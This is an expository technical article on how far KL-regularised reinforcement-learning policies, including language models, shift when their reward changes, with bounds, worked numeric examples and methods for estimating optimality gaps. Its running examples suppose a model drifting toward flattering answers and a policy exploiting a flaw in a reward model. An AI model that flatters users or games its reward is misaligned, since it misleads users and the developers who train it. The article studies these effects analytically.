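# Robustness of regularised learned policies to changes in incentives

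## Rewards, penalties and what it means for a policy to move

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The score is called the reward, and the rule the system learns for choosing its actions is called its policy. Developers use this method on robots and game-playing programs, and on large language models that have already learned to predict text. They usually combine the reward with a penalty that keeps the policy somewhat random, or close to the policy it started from. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation.

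Developers sometimes change the reward, for example to correct a scoring mistake or discourage long answers, and then train the policy again. A regularised policy is robust to changes in incentives, meaning the reward in force, if its behaviour changes little when the reward does. The penalty sets an upper limit on the change in behaviour, which can be calculated from the size of the reward change and the strength of the penalty. With weak penalties, this limit is often too high to be useful.

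### Two responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks a language model whether a business plan is sound, and the model can give only a frank response that names the plan's main flaw or a flattering one. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy for this prompt is two probabilities that sum to 1.

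Before reinforcement learning, the model gives the frank response with probability 0.8 and the flattering one with probability 0.2. This starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. It stays fixed, and the penalty measures how far the trained policy moves from it. The reward r is 0.5 for the frank response and 0.6 for the flattering one. The flattering response may score higher because the rewards come from a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate a response, and people like praise slightly more.

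Now suppose training raises the probability of flattery from 0.2 to 0.405. (The odd number has a reason, which comes below.) One measure of how far the policy has moved is total variation distance, or TV, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1, and with two responses it is simply the change in the probability of either one, here 0.205. The other measure is KL divergence:

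KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The sum runs over responses y, and the logarithm is natural. KL is zero only if the two policies are equal, and it has no upper limit. It isn't symmetric either, and here it is 0.109 from the trained policy to the reference and 0.095 in the other direction. TV is easier to interpret, because a TV of 0.205 means that the probability of any kind of behaviour has changed by at most 20.5 percentage points, but training usually penalises KL. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) compares two inequalities that give an upper bound on TV in terms of KL.

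### The penalised objective

If training only maximised expected reward, the best policy would be to flatter every time, because flattery scores 0.1 higher. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that the unpenalised optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring output even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. This optimum is not at all robust to changes in incentives. Swapping the two rewards would move it from always flattering to always frank, even if the scores had been 0.549 and 0.551.

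The usual remedy is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence:

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E_π[r] is the expected reward under the policy, and β > 0 is the regularisation strength. With many prompts, J is an average over them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives J as the typical objective for training a language model on human feedback. In that setting, the reference is often the model already trained to imitate example answers. The penalty is used because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

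*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses β to weight the penalty for moving away from the reference. In the example, β is 0.1. Staying at the reference gives an expected reward of 0.520 with no penalty. Flattering every time gives 0.600, but its KL from the reference is log 5, or 1.609, so the penalty is 0.161 and the net reward is 0.439. The best policy lies between these two, flattering with probability 0.405 for a net reward of 0.530.

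That optimum has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the textbook derivation. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, differentiate the objective with respect to each π(y), and set the result to zero:

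r(y) − β · ( log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, and exponentiating gives the formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it without calculus by rewriting J(π) as a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*). Since KL is never negative, and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, π* is the only maximiser. The same identity shows that a policy's shortfall from the maximum of J equals β · KL(π ‖ π*), so the shortfall measures how far the policy is from the optimum. Dymetman traces the formula to statistical physics and to control theory of the mid-2000s, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

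With two responses, the optimal odds of flattery are the reference odds times exp(reward difference/β). The reference odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The reward difference and β are both 0.1, so the multiplier is e, about 2.718. This gives optimal odds of 0.68, or a probability of 0.405. The rewards and β affect the odds only through the ratio of the reward difference to β, so adding a constant to both rewards changes nothing, and a reported β of 0.1 means very little without the scale of the reward.

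Suppose the developers notice the flattery and revise the reward, so that the frank response now earns 0.6 and the flattering one 0.5. They train again from the same reference, and training finds the new optimum exactly. How far the policy moves depends on β:

| β | Probability of flattery, old reward | Probability of flattery, new reward | TV between the two optima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.184 | 0.032 |
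| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.084 | 0.320 |
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 0.00001 | 0.9998 |

The reward change is the same in every row. At β = 1 the effect of retraining is hardly noticeable, while at β = 0.01 the penalised policy flips, behaving almost exactly like the unpenalised one. At any β, a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. This limit rarely applies strictly to language models because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, individual tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text) usually have nonzero probability, though whole sequences can be astronomically unlikely.

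Many systems outside language use an entropy bonus instead, which rewards the policy for staying random. This is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. If all k actions are equally likely under π_ref, then KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals log k minus the entropy of π, and the constant log k does not affect which policy is best. Results about one form therefore carry over to the other. In the example, with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the old optimal policy would choose flattery with probability 0.731.

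Notation varies between papers. Some use τ or α instead of β. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses η = 1/β, so a large η there means a weak penalty.

### Strong convexity

The penalty stabilises the optimum by adding curvature, as an example in one variable shows. The function f(x) = (μ/2)(x − x₀)² is a parabola with its minimum at x₀ and curvature μ. If f(x) is within ε of the minimum value, then x is within √(2ε/μ) of x₀. Adding a line of slope s to f moves the minimum by s/μ. With μ = 1, an ε of 0.005 allows a distance of 0.1, and a slope of 0.1 moves the minimum by 0.1. With μ = 0.01, the same ε allows a distance of 1, and the same slope moves the minimum by 10.

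A function is strongly convex with constant μ if it lies above its tangent at any point by at least (μ/2) times the squared distance from that point. This means it curves at least as much as the parabola (μ/2)x² everywhere. For such a function, the first fact still holds, and the second becomes an upper limit on how far the minimum can move.

The expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so changing the reward changes only the slope of the objective, and all the curvature comes from the penalty. Negative entropy, Σ π(y) log π(y), is strongly convex over probability distributions with constant 1 when distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the TV. *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019) gives a short proof, which applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the second derivatives, 1/π(y) in each coordinate. The proof needs the probabilities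 to sum to 1, and the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that the property fails over non-negative vectors in general. The constant is easy to check for two responses. If p is the probability of flattery, the second derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4. This corresponds to a constant of 1 because a change in p counts twice in the summed distance, and the distance is squared.

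KL divergence from a fixed reference is negative entropy plus a term linear in π, so it has the same curvature as negative entropy. Multiplying it by β makes its strong convexity constant β, so the objective J, which training maximises, is strongly concave with the same constant. The two facts about the parabola therefore give two bounds, one on a policy's distance from the optimum and one on how far the optimum moves.

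J is concave as a function of the probabilities, but training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and J need not be concave as a function of those weights. Developers train large language models with an approximate optimiser such as PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, rather than finding π* by listing every response. Korbak and colleagues add that π* may lie outside the set of distributions the network can represent. Using π* as a stand-in for the trained model therefore requires showing that the model got close to it.

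### Many steps

Most of the theory covers agents that act repeatedly. In a Markov decision process, the agent observes a state s, draws an action a from π(·|s), receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a. The policy π gives a distribution over actions for each state. A reward that arrives k steps later is weighted by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The sum of these weights, 1/(1 − γ), is the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. A language model can be described this way if each token is an action and the text so far is the state, as in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025). The business plan example is the one-step case.

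*A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) analyses policies that are subject to a strongly convex penalty at every state. Write q(s, a) for the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted, penalised value of everything that follows it. At each state the best policy maximises the average q minus the penalty, so with a KL penalty it is proportional to π_ref · exp(q/β), which is the earlier formula with q in place of r. The paper proves that this optimum is unique. It also proves that, when value is measured without the penalty, the policy that is best under the penalty falls short of the maximum by at most (U − L)/(1 − γ), where U and L are the largest and smallest values the penalty can take. For an entropy bonus with two actions, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 6.9, while discounted rewards between 0 and 1 can total at most 100. Long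 horizons make robustness harder because a reward change in one state alters q in every state that can lead there, and small changes at each step can add up.

### Three events that go by one name

"A change in incentives" can refer to at least three situations, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

Developers may change the reward and retrain the policy, which is the event in the table above. The main theorems are about how far the new policy is from the old one.

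Alternatively, someone can keep the policy and change only the reward by which they judge it, so none of the policy's probabilities move. Under the revised reward, the policy that flatters with probability 0.405 has an expected reward of 0.560, up from 0.540. It was optimal under the original reward, but it now falls 0.038 short of the best attainable value of J.

A fixed policy may also read about an incentive in its input, as when a prompt offers the model payment. Experiments can then compare the policy's responses to two different prompts. The penalty ties each response to the reference model's responses to the same prompt, but it does not limit how much the reference model's own responses differ between the two prompts. Such experiments have had mixed results. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports no significant effect from telling models that they would earn money for a task, and *Manipulation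 Is Task-Dependent* (2026) likewise found that incentives merely stated in a prompt apparently had no effect. But in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), changing only the units of a game's stated payoffs shifted one model's cooperation by 0.636, and the five models often moved in opposite directions. These experiments test how a model responds to incentives described in its input, not how retraining would change it, so steady answers across prompts are not enough to call a model "robust to incentives" in general.

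For the first event, two trained policies can differ because their optima differ, or because either training run stopped short of its own optimum. A judge of a claim that the difference is small has these questions to answer, in order:

1. How near is each policy to its optimum?
2. How large is the reward change, including on responses that the old policy almost never gave?
3. How strong is the penalty, in the same units as the reward?
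4. Did the training run meet the assumptions, so that the objective in the theorem is the one the developers optimised?
5. Does deployment feed back on the reward, so that the new policy brings about a further change?

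## From a shortfall in the objective to a distance from the optimum

Training rarely stops exactly at the optimum π*. The optimality gap, ε, is the amount by which a policy's penalised objective falls short of the best attainable value, so ε = J(π*) − J(π). Because J is strongly concave, the shortfall limits the distance from π*, as it did for the parabola. The general form of this limit is the quadratic growth inequality:

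J(π*) − J(π) ≥ (μ/2) · ‖π − π*‖²

With a KL penalty, μ is β and the distance is twice the TV, so ε ≥ 2β · TV², or TV ≤ √(ε/(2β)).

The gap has to be measured in J, and it can't be computed from a record of reward alone. In the business plan example at β = 0.1, a policy that always flatters earns more reward than the optimum, but its J is about 0.09 lower and its TV distance from the optimum is 0.595. Over many steps, the optimum can give up far more reward, as the bound of Geist and colleagues allows.

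### The exact gap and what it implies

With a KL penalty, Dymetman's identity gives the gap exactly. To derive it, take logarithms in the formula for π* and rearrange:

r(y) = β · log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

The objective J(π) is the average of r(y) − β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) over responses drawn from π. Substituting for r(y) cancels the reference policy and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

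The last term vanishes at π = π*, so the maximum of J is β · log Z, and the gap is

ε = β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) do this calculation for an entropy bonus in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. The example confirms it for a KL penalty. Staying at the reference leaves a gap in the objective of 0.0095, which is β times the KL of 0.095 from the reference to the optimum.

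Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2 · TV², then gives TV ≤ √(ε/(2β)) again. The two derivations give the same bound because KL(π ‖ π*) is the amount by which negative entropy at π exceeds the value there of its tangent at π*. Mei and colleagues derive Pinsker's inequality from strong convexity in this way.

Suppose a training run ends with a gap of 0.002, on a scale where the two rewards are 0.5 and 0.6. The table gives the resulting limits at three penalty strengths. The fourth column uses the other inequality in Canonne's note, due to Bretagnolle and Huber: TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)). The last column gives the largest TV that this gap permits in the two-response example, computed directly.

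| β | KL to the optimum, ε/β | TV limit, Pinsker | TV limit, Bretagnolle–Huber | Largest TV in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.044 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.021 |

At β = 0.001, Pinsker's bound is vacuous, since the TV distance between two policies cannot exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound always stays below 1 and is tighter than Pinsker's once KL exceeds about 1.59, but here it is 0.93, which is hardly more useful.

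The last column moves the other way. With a weak penalty, the optimal policy flatters almost every time, and each frank response lowers the reward by nearly 0.1. A policy whose objective is 0.002 below the optimum can therefore be frank only about 2% of the time. Knowing the rewards of all the responses gives a much tighter bound than the general formula, but nobody can list them for a language model.

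Without that knowledge, the bound cannot be made much tighter. Suppose again that β = 0.001, and that the prompt has many good responses. The trained policy might give only responses from a set to which π* assigns a total probability of 0.135, in the same relative proportions as π*. Its KL from the optimum is then −log 0.135, or about 2, so its gap in J is 0.002, while its TV is 0.865. This policy has lost most of the optimum's range of behaviour, but a noisy evaluation could easily miss the gap.

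To guarantee a TV of at most t, a developer needs a gap of at most 2βt². For t = 0.05, that is 0.0005 at β = 0.1 and 0.000005 at β = 0.001. For two runs on the same reward, the limit on the TV between them is the sum of the limits on each run's distance from their shared optimum. If both stop with a gap of 0.002 at β = 0.01, that sum is 0.63, even without a change in reward. A change in reward adds the distance between the two optima to the limit.

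With many prompts, the gap is an average over them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way for language models, replacing the reward with a cost based on how heavily users edit a response. The same bound, √(ε/(2β)), holds for the TV averaged over prompts, but it constrains the policy much less on any one prompt. If a prompt makes up a thousandth of the training distribution, an average gap of 0.002 at β = 0.1 is compatible with a KL of 20 on that prompt, where the policy could do almost anything.

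### States that the policy rarely visits

The same weakness appears, in a sharper form, when an agent acts over many steps. Mei and colleagues prove what they call the soft sub-optimality lemma, an exact formula for the gap in a Markov decision process:

ε = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ_s d(s) · β · KL( π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) )

Here d(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy π spends in state s, and these shares sum to 1. In any state, the one-step identity holds with q, the long-run value of an action, in place of r. Acting once according to π and following π* afterwards therefore lowers the objective by β times the KL in that state. Continuing to follow π adds a loss of this form in each state it visits, and the gap is the discounted sum of these losses along its path. Mei and colleagues prove this for entropy bonuses. A KL penalty is an entropy bonus with β · log π_ref added to the reward, so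 the formula covers that case too.

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance from the optimum, averaged over the policy's own discounted state visits, is at most √((1 − γ)ε/(2β)). With γ = 0.99, a total gap of 0.2 corresponds to the one-step gap of 0.002 in the table.

A two-state example shows how little this average can reveal. An agent handles one invoice per step. One invoice in a thousand contains an obvious error, regardless of the agent's earlier actions, and the rest are ordinary. Training uses an entropy bonus, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. On a faulty invoice, the optimal policy queries it with probability 0.99 and pays it otherwise. Suppose the trained policy is optimal on ordinary invoices but pays faulty ones with probability 0.99 and queries them otherwise.

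On faulty invoices the TV is 0.98 and the KL is 4.50. The gap is 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 4.50 = 0.045, which is small given that rewards between 0 and 1 could total as much as 100. A second agent with the same gap spread evenly over both kinds of invoice would have a TV of at most 0.047 on each. Only the first agent pays nearly every faulty invoice. If a supplier's software then broke and half of all invoices were faulty, the first agent's gap would rise to 22.5 with no change in its policy.

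In this example the agent does not influence which state comes next. When it does, the weights d(s) depend on the states π visits, not those π* visits. If an agent never opens attachments, what it would do after opening one adds nothing to the shortfall, even if the optimal policy opens them often. The shortfall from avoiding attachments appears only in the state where the agent declines to open them.

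Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, restore a limit on every state by assumption. They suppose that every policy spends at least a share d of its time in every state, and prove that the gap is then at least

βd / (2(1 − γ) · ln 2) · ‖π − π*‖²

where the distance is now Euclidean, over all states and actions together. For the invoice agent, d is 0.001. A gap of 0.045 then permits a squared distance of up to 6.2, but with two states and two actions the squared distance can never exceed 4. So even here the bound is vacuous. Since the shares sum to 1, d can be at most one divided by the number of states. For a language model, where each possible text is a state, it is effectively zero.

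Training is also unlikely to correct errors that the gap does not measure. In an example from Mei and colleagues, each state leads only back to itself, and the starting distribution excludes one state. Without a penalty, the gradient of expected reward is zero in that state, so gradient ascent does not change the policy there. The gradient they derive for the entropy-regularised objective contains the same factor d(s).

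### Closeness does not guarantee a small gap

A small gap with a strong penalty implies a small TV, but the gap can be large even when the TV is small. The KL from π to π* is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π* never gives, which includes every response with zero probability under the reference. A policy within a TV of 0.001 of the optimum can therefore have an infinite gap.

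Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but they come close enough for this to matter. A particular response of 100 tokens can easily have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose a policy copies the optimum except that, once in a thousand times, it gives that exact response. The TV is 0.001 and the KL is about 0.084, so at β = 0.1 the gap is 0.0084, four times the gap in the table. Putting this gap back into Pinsker's formula gives an upper bound on the TV of 0.205, about 200 times the true distance. A large gap therefore does not prove that a policy behaves very differently from the optimum, since it may come from a rare response that the reference almost never produces.

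Closeness in log-probability does guarantee a small gap, and this provides one of the two ways to measure it.

### Estimating the gap when the optimum is unknown

For a large language model, a developer has to estimate the gap from samples. J(π) is simple to estimate by averaging r(y) − β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) over responses drawn from the trained policy. The maximum is β · log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) gives the corresponding maximum for an entropy bonus, with a sum over actions instead of an average. The direct method is to estimate Z from reference samples and subtract J(π) from β · log Z.

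This breaks down when β is small. Suppose one response in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 1, while every other response scores 0.5. At β = 0.1 the exploit hardly matters, and the maximum of J is 0.500. At β = 0.01, exp(r/β) is so much larger for the exploit that this one response accounts for nearly all of Z, and the maximum is 0.862. But a sample of 10,000 responses from the reference has about a 1% chance of containing the exploit. If the sample misses it, the estimated maximum is 0.500, and a policy with a J of 0.498 appears to have a gap of 0.002 when the true gap is 0.364.

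The relative sampling error of Z with n samples is √((C − 1)/n), where C is the average of (π*/π_ref)² over responses from the reference. In this example C is 1.02 at β = 0.1 and about a million at β = 0.01. Misra and colleagues use C to measure how well the reference covers the optimum, and the sample size they require for reinforcement learning from estimated costs includes a term proportional to C. The estimate of log Z is also biased downward, because the logarithm of a sample average is, in expectation, below the logarithm of the true mean. The method therefore tends to make policies look closer to the optimum than they are.

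The other method needs no estimate of Z. Define

c(y) = r(y) − β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

At the optimum, c(y) equals β · log Z for every response y to a given prompt. Nachum and colleagues prove the multi-step version for entropy bonuses, where c equals the value of the current state minus the discounted value of the next one. A developer can therefore score several responses to one prompt and check whether c is the same for all of them. The responses have to share a prompt because the constant differs between prompts.

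In the business plan example at β = 0.1, the optimum gives c = 0.5295 for both responses. A policy that flatters with probability 0.504 gives 0.508 for flattery and 0.548 for frankness. Mei and colleagues prove that if c stays within h of some constant for every response, the gap is at most h²/(2β) and the TV is at most h/(2β). Here h is 0.020, so the gap is at most 0.002 and the TV at most 0.10. The true values are 0.002 and 0.099. At β = 0.01, the same h would limit the gap only to 0.02, and the TV limit would be 1, which holds for any two policies.

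In practice a developer will have a sample of responses and no guarantee that holds for every response. When c varies little compared with β, the gap is approximately the variance of c under the trained policy divided by 2β. In the example this again gives 0.002.

Nachum and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal if it satisfies the consistency condition for all states and all actions. The check has a serious weakness because a sample from the policy covers only the responses the policy already gives. For example, a policy could collapse to always giving the frank response, which the penalty should prevent. Every sample would then have the same c, so the variance would be zero and the policy would appear exactly optimal, even though its true gap is 0.052 and its TV from the optimum is 0.405.

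The remedy is to include responses from other sources in the test, such as the reference policy, earlier versions of the model or people. A developer can do this because the condition holds at the optimum along any sequence of actions, whoever produced it. Nachum and colleagues used this property to build a training method, Path Consistency Learning, which reduces the squared violation of the condition on both fresh and stored sequences. They warn that in an environment with random transitions the sampled squared error is a biased estimate, because chance variation in the next state counts as inconsistency. A language model writing text does not have this problem, since the next state is the old text plus the chosen token, but the problem returns once a user or an external tool replies.

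Both methods can miss a rare, high-scoring response that no sample contains. The consistency check is the better choice at small β, provided the test set includes responses that the trained policy has stopped giving. Searching for high-reward responses and adding them to the set would help more than drawing further random samples.

### When the algorithm optimises a different problem

Some algorithms don't optimise J directly. Relative entropy policy search (REPS), a method from robotics, penalises the KL divergence between the frequencies with which the agent and a reference policy take each action in each state. It solves an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one unknown value per state, and then converts those values into a policy. This gives the exact optimum if the dual is solved exactly, but an optimiser only gets near the solution. The frequencies implied by an approximate solution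 may be ones that no policy could produce, so it isn't obvious that the resulting policy is any good.

Pacchiano, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Near Optimal Policy Optimization via REPS*, prove that it is, under two coverage assumptions: the reference takes every action in every state with at least some minimum frequency, and every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. Their argument has two steps. A small shortfall in the dual implies a small gradient, because the dual is smooth. A small gradient in turn limits the gap of the extracted policy. In the notation used here, a dual shortfall of ε′ gives a policy gap of at most

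√(2(|S| + 1)ε′/β) · (2 + c″)/(1 − γ)

where |S| is the number of states and c″ is a positive term that grows as coverage gets worse.

Because the bound on the policy gap depends on the square root of the dual shortfall, a small gap requires a much smaller shortfall. With 1,000 states, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a policy gap of 0.002 requires a dual shortfall below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, even if c″ is ignored. The result proves that the conversion is sound in principle, but developers could not use it to certify a real run. Pacchiano and colleagues also bound the number of steps needed to reach a gap of ε. With exact knowledge of the environment, the bound for accelerated gradient descent is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)²ε). When the algorithm has to learn from samples, the bound is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴), and at γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁸ alone is 10¹⁶.

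These theorems concern the value the policy attains. Its distance from the optimum follows from quadratic growth. The REPS objective is strongly concave in the state-action frequencies with constant β, so a policy with gap ε has frequencies within a TV distance of √(ε/(2β)) of the optimal ones. This is the one-step formula applied to how often the agent takes each action in each state. A state that both policies seldom reach contributes almost nothing to that distance, so if faulty invoices are rare, an agent could pay every one of them and still satisfy the bound.

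## From a change in reward to a shift in the optimum

Even if training finds the optimum exactly, changing the reward usually changes the optimum. In this section, δ is the largest absolute change in reward over all situations and actions. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how the optimal policy depends on the reward, first without a penalty and then with an entropy bonus. Without a penalty, an arbitrarily small δ can change which action is optimal.

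### Stable values, unstable choices

With no penalty, let q(s, a) be the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max q(s′, a′) ]

The expectation is over the next state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the reward changes by at most δ, and let D be the largest resulting change in any q. Since no q changes by more than D, neither does their maximum, so the right-hand side changes by at most δ + γD. Therefore D ≤ δ + γD, or D ≤ δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, no q changes by more than 0.1. Xu treats this as a standard result of dynamic programming.

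The optimal action has no such stability when two actions tie. To prove this, Xu takes the old values, raises q by a small amount ε for one of the tied actions, and leaves the other tied actions unchanged. Xu then solves the Bellman equation for the reward that would produce these values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, and the raised action is now the only optimal one. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, a tiny change in reward can make a policy that used to choose the other action switch completely. A policy that split its probability evenly over m tied actions moves by a TV of (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.99 for a hundred.

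Xu argues that ties are common in language models. A reward that checks only the final answer gives the same score to every chain of reasoning that reaches the same answer. A learned reward model will rarely give two responses exactly the same score, but a near-tie is almost as fragile.

Xu also proves that the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward if each state has a single best action, both for the original reward and for every reward close to it. When the number of actions is finite, continuity means that small enough changes have no effect at all. The theorem doesn't specify how small is small enough, but the bound on q does. Call the gap in q between the best action and the runner-up the lead. A reward change can lower the best action's value by at most δ/(1 − γ) and raise a rival's by at most the same amount. The optimal action therefore survives if

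lead > 2δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the lead must exceed 0.2. In the one-step business plan example, flattery leads by 0.1, so without a penalty it remains the best response under any change with δ below 0.05. The developers' revision had a δ of 0.1, which fails the test, and the best response did change. Failing the test doesn't prove that the action will change, because a revision may raise the leader's reward.

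Adding the same constant to every reward raises every q equally and does not change the optimal actions. The test can therefore use the span of the change, meaning its largest value minus its smallest, and becomes lead > span/(1 − γ). The span is at most 2δ. An agent that can end the task early is an exception, because a positive constant added to every step gives it more reward for continuing.

### The one-step bound

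A penalty makes the optimum unique and limits how far it can move. Call the old and new rewards r₁ and r₂, the penalised objectives J₁ and J₂, and their optimal policies π₁ and π₂. Let T be the TV between the two policies. Quadratic growth applies to each objective:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ 2βT²

J₂(π₂) − J₂(π₁) ≥ 2βT²

Add the two lines. If β and the reference policy are the same in both runs, the penalties cancel, and the left-hand sides sum to

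Σ ( π₁(y) − π₂(y) ) · ( r₁(y) − r₂(y) )

The two policies differ by moving a total probability of T from some responses to others. That can alter the average of r₁ − r₂ by at most T times its span, and so by at most 2δT. Hence 4βT² ≤ 2δT, or

TV(π₁, π₂) ≤ δ/(2β)

The optimal policy maximises the objective on each prompt separately, so this limit holds on every prompt, with δ measured on that prompt. The limit from the optimality gap held only on average over prompts.

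### A limit on odds

The exact formula for the optimum gives a second limit, which is often more useful. Write Δ(y) for the change in reward r₂(y) − r₁(y). Dividing the formula for π₂ by the formula for π₁ cancels the reference policy:

π₂(y)/π₁(y) = exp( Δ(y)/β ) / C

where C is the same for every response to the prompt. The odds of one response against another therefore change by a factor of exp of the difference in their Δ, divided by β. This factor is at most exp(span/β), and so at most exp(2δ/β). The same limit applies to the odds of any kind of behaviour against everything else, because averaging the ratios over a group of responses cannot take them outside their range.

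This also leads to a sharper limit on TV. The logarithm of the odds moves by at most span/β. A move of fixed size in log-odds changes a probability most when it is centred on even odds, starting at −span/(2β) and ending at +span/(2β). The difference between the probabilities at those two points is the hyperbolic tangent of span/(4β), so

TV(π₁, π₂) ≤ tanh( span/(4β) )

This bound is always below 1. When the span is 2δ and δ is small compared with β, the bound is almost equal to δ/(2β). No general bound that uses only the span and β can be tighter, because this one is reached exactly when there are two responses with the right starting odds.

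In the business plan example at β = 0.1, the reward for the frank response rose by 0.1 and the reward for the flattering one fell by 0.1, so the span is 0.2. The linear bound on the shift in the optimum is 0.5 and the sharper bound is 0.462. The actual shift was 0.320, as the probability of flattery fell from 0.405 to 0.084. In the worst case, it would have fallen from 0.731 to 0.269. The actual shift was smaller because the reference policy favoured frankness, so the probability moved over a range that was not centred on 0.5, and the same change in log-odds had less effect.

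Softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) measured how sensitive softmax is in reinforcement-learning policies by perturbing the action scores of a randomly initialised PPO agent in 25,000 states. In a cart-balancing task with two actions and a scaling coefficient of 4, the measured sensitivity was 1.9996, and the theoretical maximum was 2. An untrained agent probably gives both actions nearly equal probabilities in most states, so a policy with strong preferences might be much less sensitive.

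### Two tied responses

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and their rewards are equal. If the developers then add 0.01 to the reward for one response, the odds of that response become exp(0.01/β).

| β | Probability after the bonus | TV between the optima | Bound δ/(2β) | Bound tanh(span/4β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
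| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.49995 | 5 | 0.987 |
| No penalty | 1 | 0.5 | None | None |

Only one reward changed, so the span is 0.01 rather than 0.02, which makes the linear bound about twice the true movement in the first two rows. The TV in the last row is for an old policy that split the tie evenly. It would be 1 if the old policy had always given the other response.

The penalty replaces the jump in the optimal policy with a gradual change, spread over a range of rewards proportional to β. For a response's probability to rise from 10% to 90%, its reward advantage must rise by 4.4β, which is 0.44 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0044 at β = 0.001. Xu proves that an entropy bonus makes the optimal policy a continuous function of the reward, which holds at any β above zero. But at β = 0.001, a reward increase of 0.01 has practically the same effect as with no penalty. A claim that regularised training made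 a policy stable therefore means little without a value for δ/β.

The effect of a bonus also depends on how many responses get it. Suppose a prompt has a thousand equally good responses, half of them short, and the reference gives each the same probability. If every short response gets the bonus, the total probability of a short response matches the table exactly. If only one response gets it, its probability rises only from 0.001 to 0.0027 at β = 0.01. A mild length penalty can therefore change a model's style more than a bonus of the same size for one particular phrasing.

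Xu suggests that developers can deliberately exploit ties by adding small bonuses for a required format or small penalties for long reasoning. In a penalised run, this works only if the bonus is large compared with β. At β = 0.1, a format bonus of 0.01 would shift the probabilities of two tied responses by 2.5 percentage points.

### Rare behaviours

A TV bound is a poor guide to behaviour that the old policy almost never shows. Suppose the optimum for the old reward gives some harmful response one time in a million. A TV of 0.05 would allow the new optimum to give it 5% of the time, a 50,000-fold increase. The limit on odds rules out an increase that large.

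| δ/β | Bound on TV, δ/(2β) | Largest factor on odds | Highest new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.22 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.0000074 |
| 3 | 1.5 (vacuous) | 403 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 5 (vacuous) | 485 million | 0.998 |

At δ = 3β, the linear TV bound excludes nothing and the tanh bound allows a TV distance of up to 0.905, but the probability of the one-in-a-million harmful response still cannot exceed 0.04%. At δ = 10β, this limit also excludes nothing, and the response could become nearly certain.

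The odds can fall by this factor as well as rise by it. If the old optimum added a warning in 99% of responses to dangerous requests, the odds of a warning were 99 to 1. At δ = β they could fall to 13.4 to 1, a probability of 93%.

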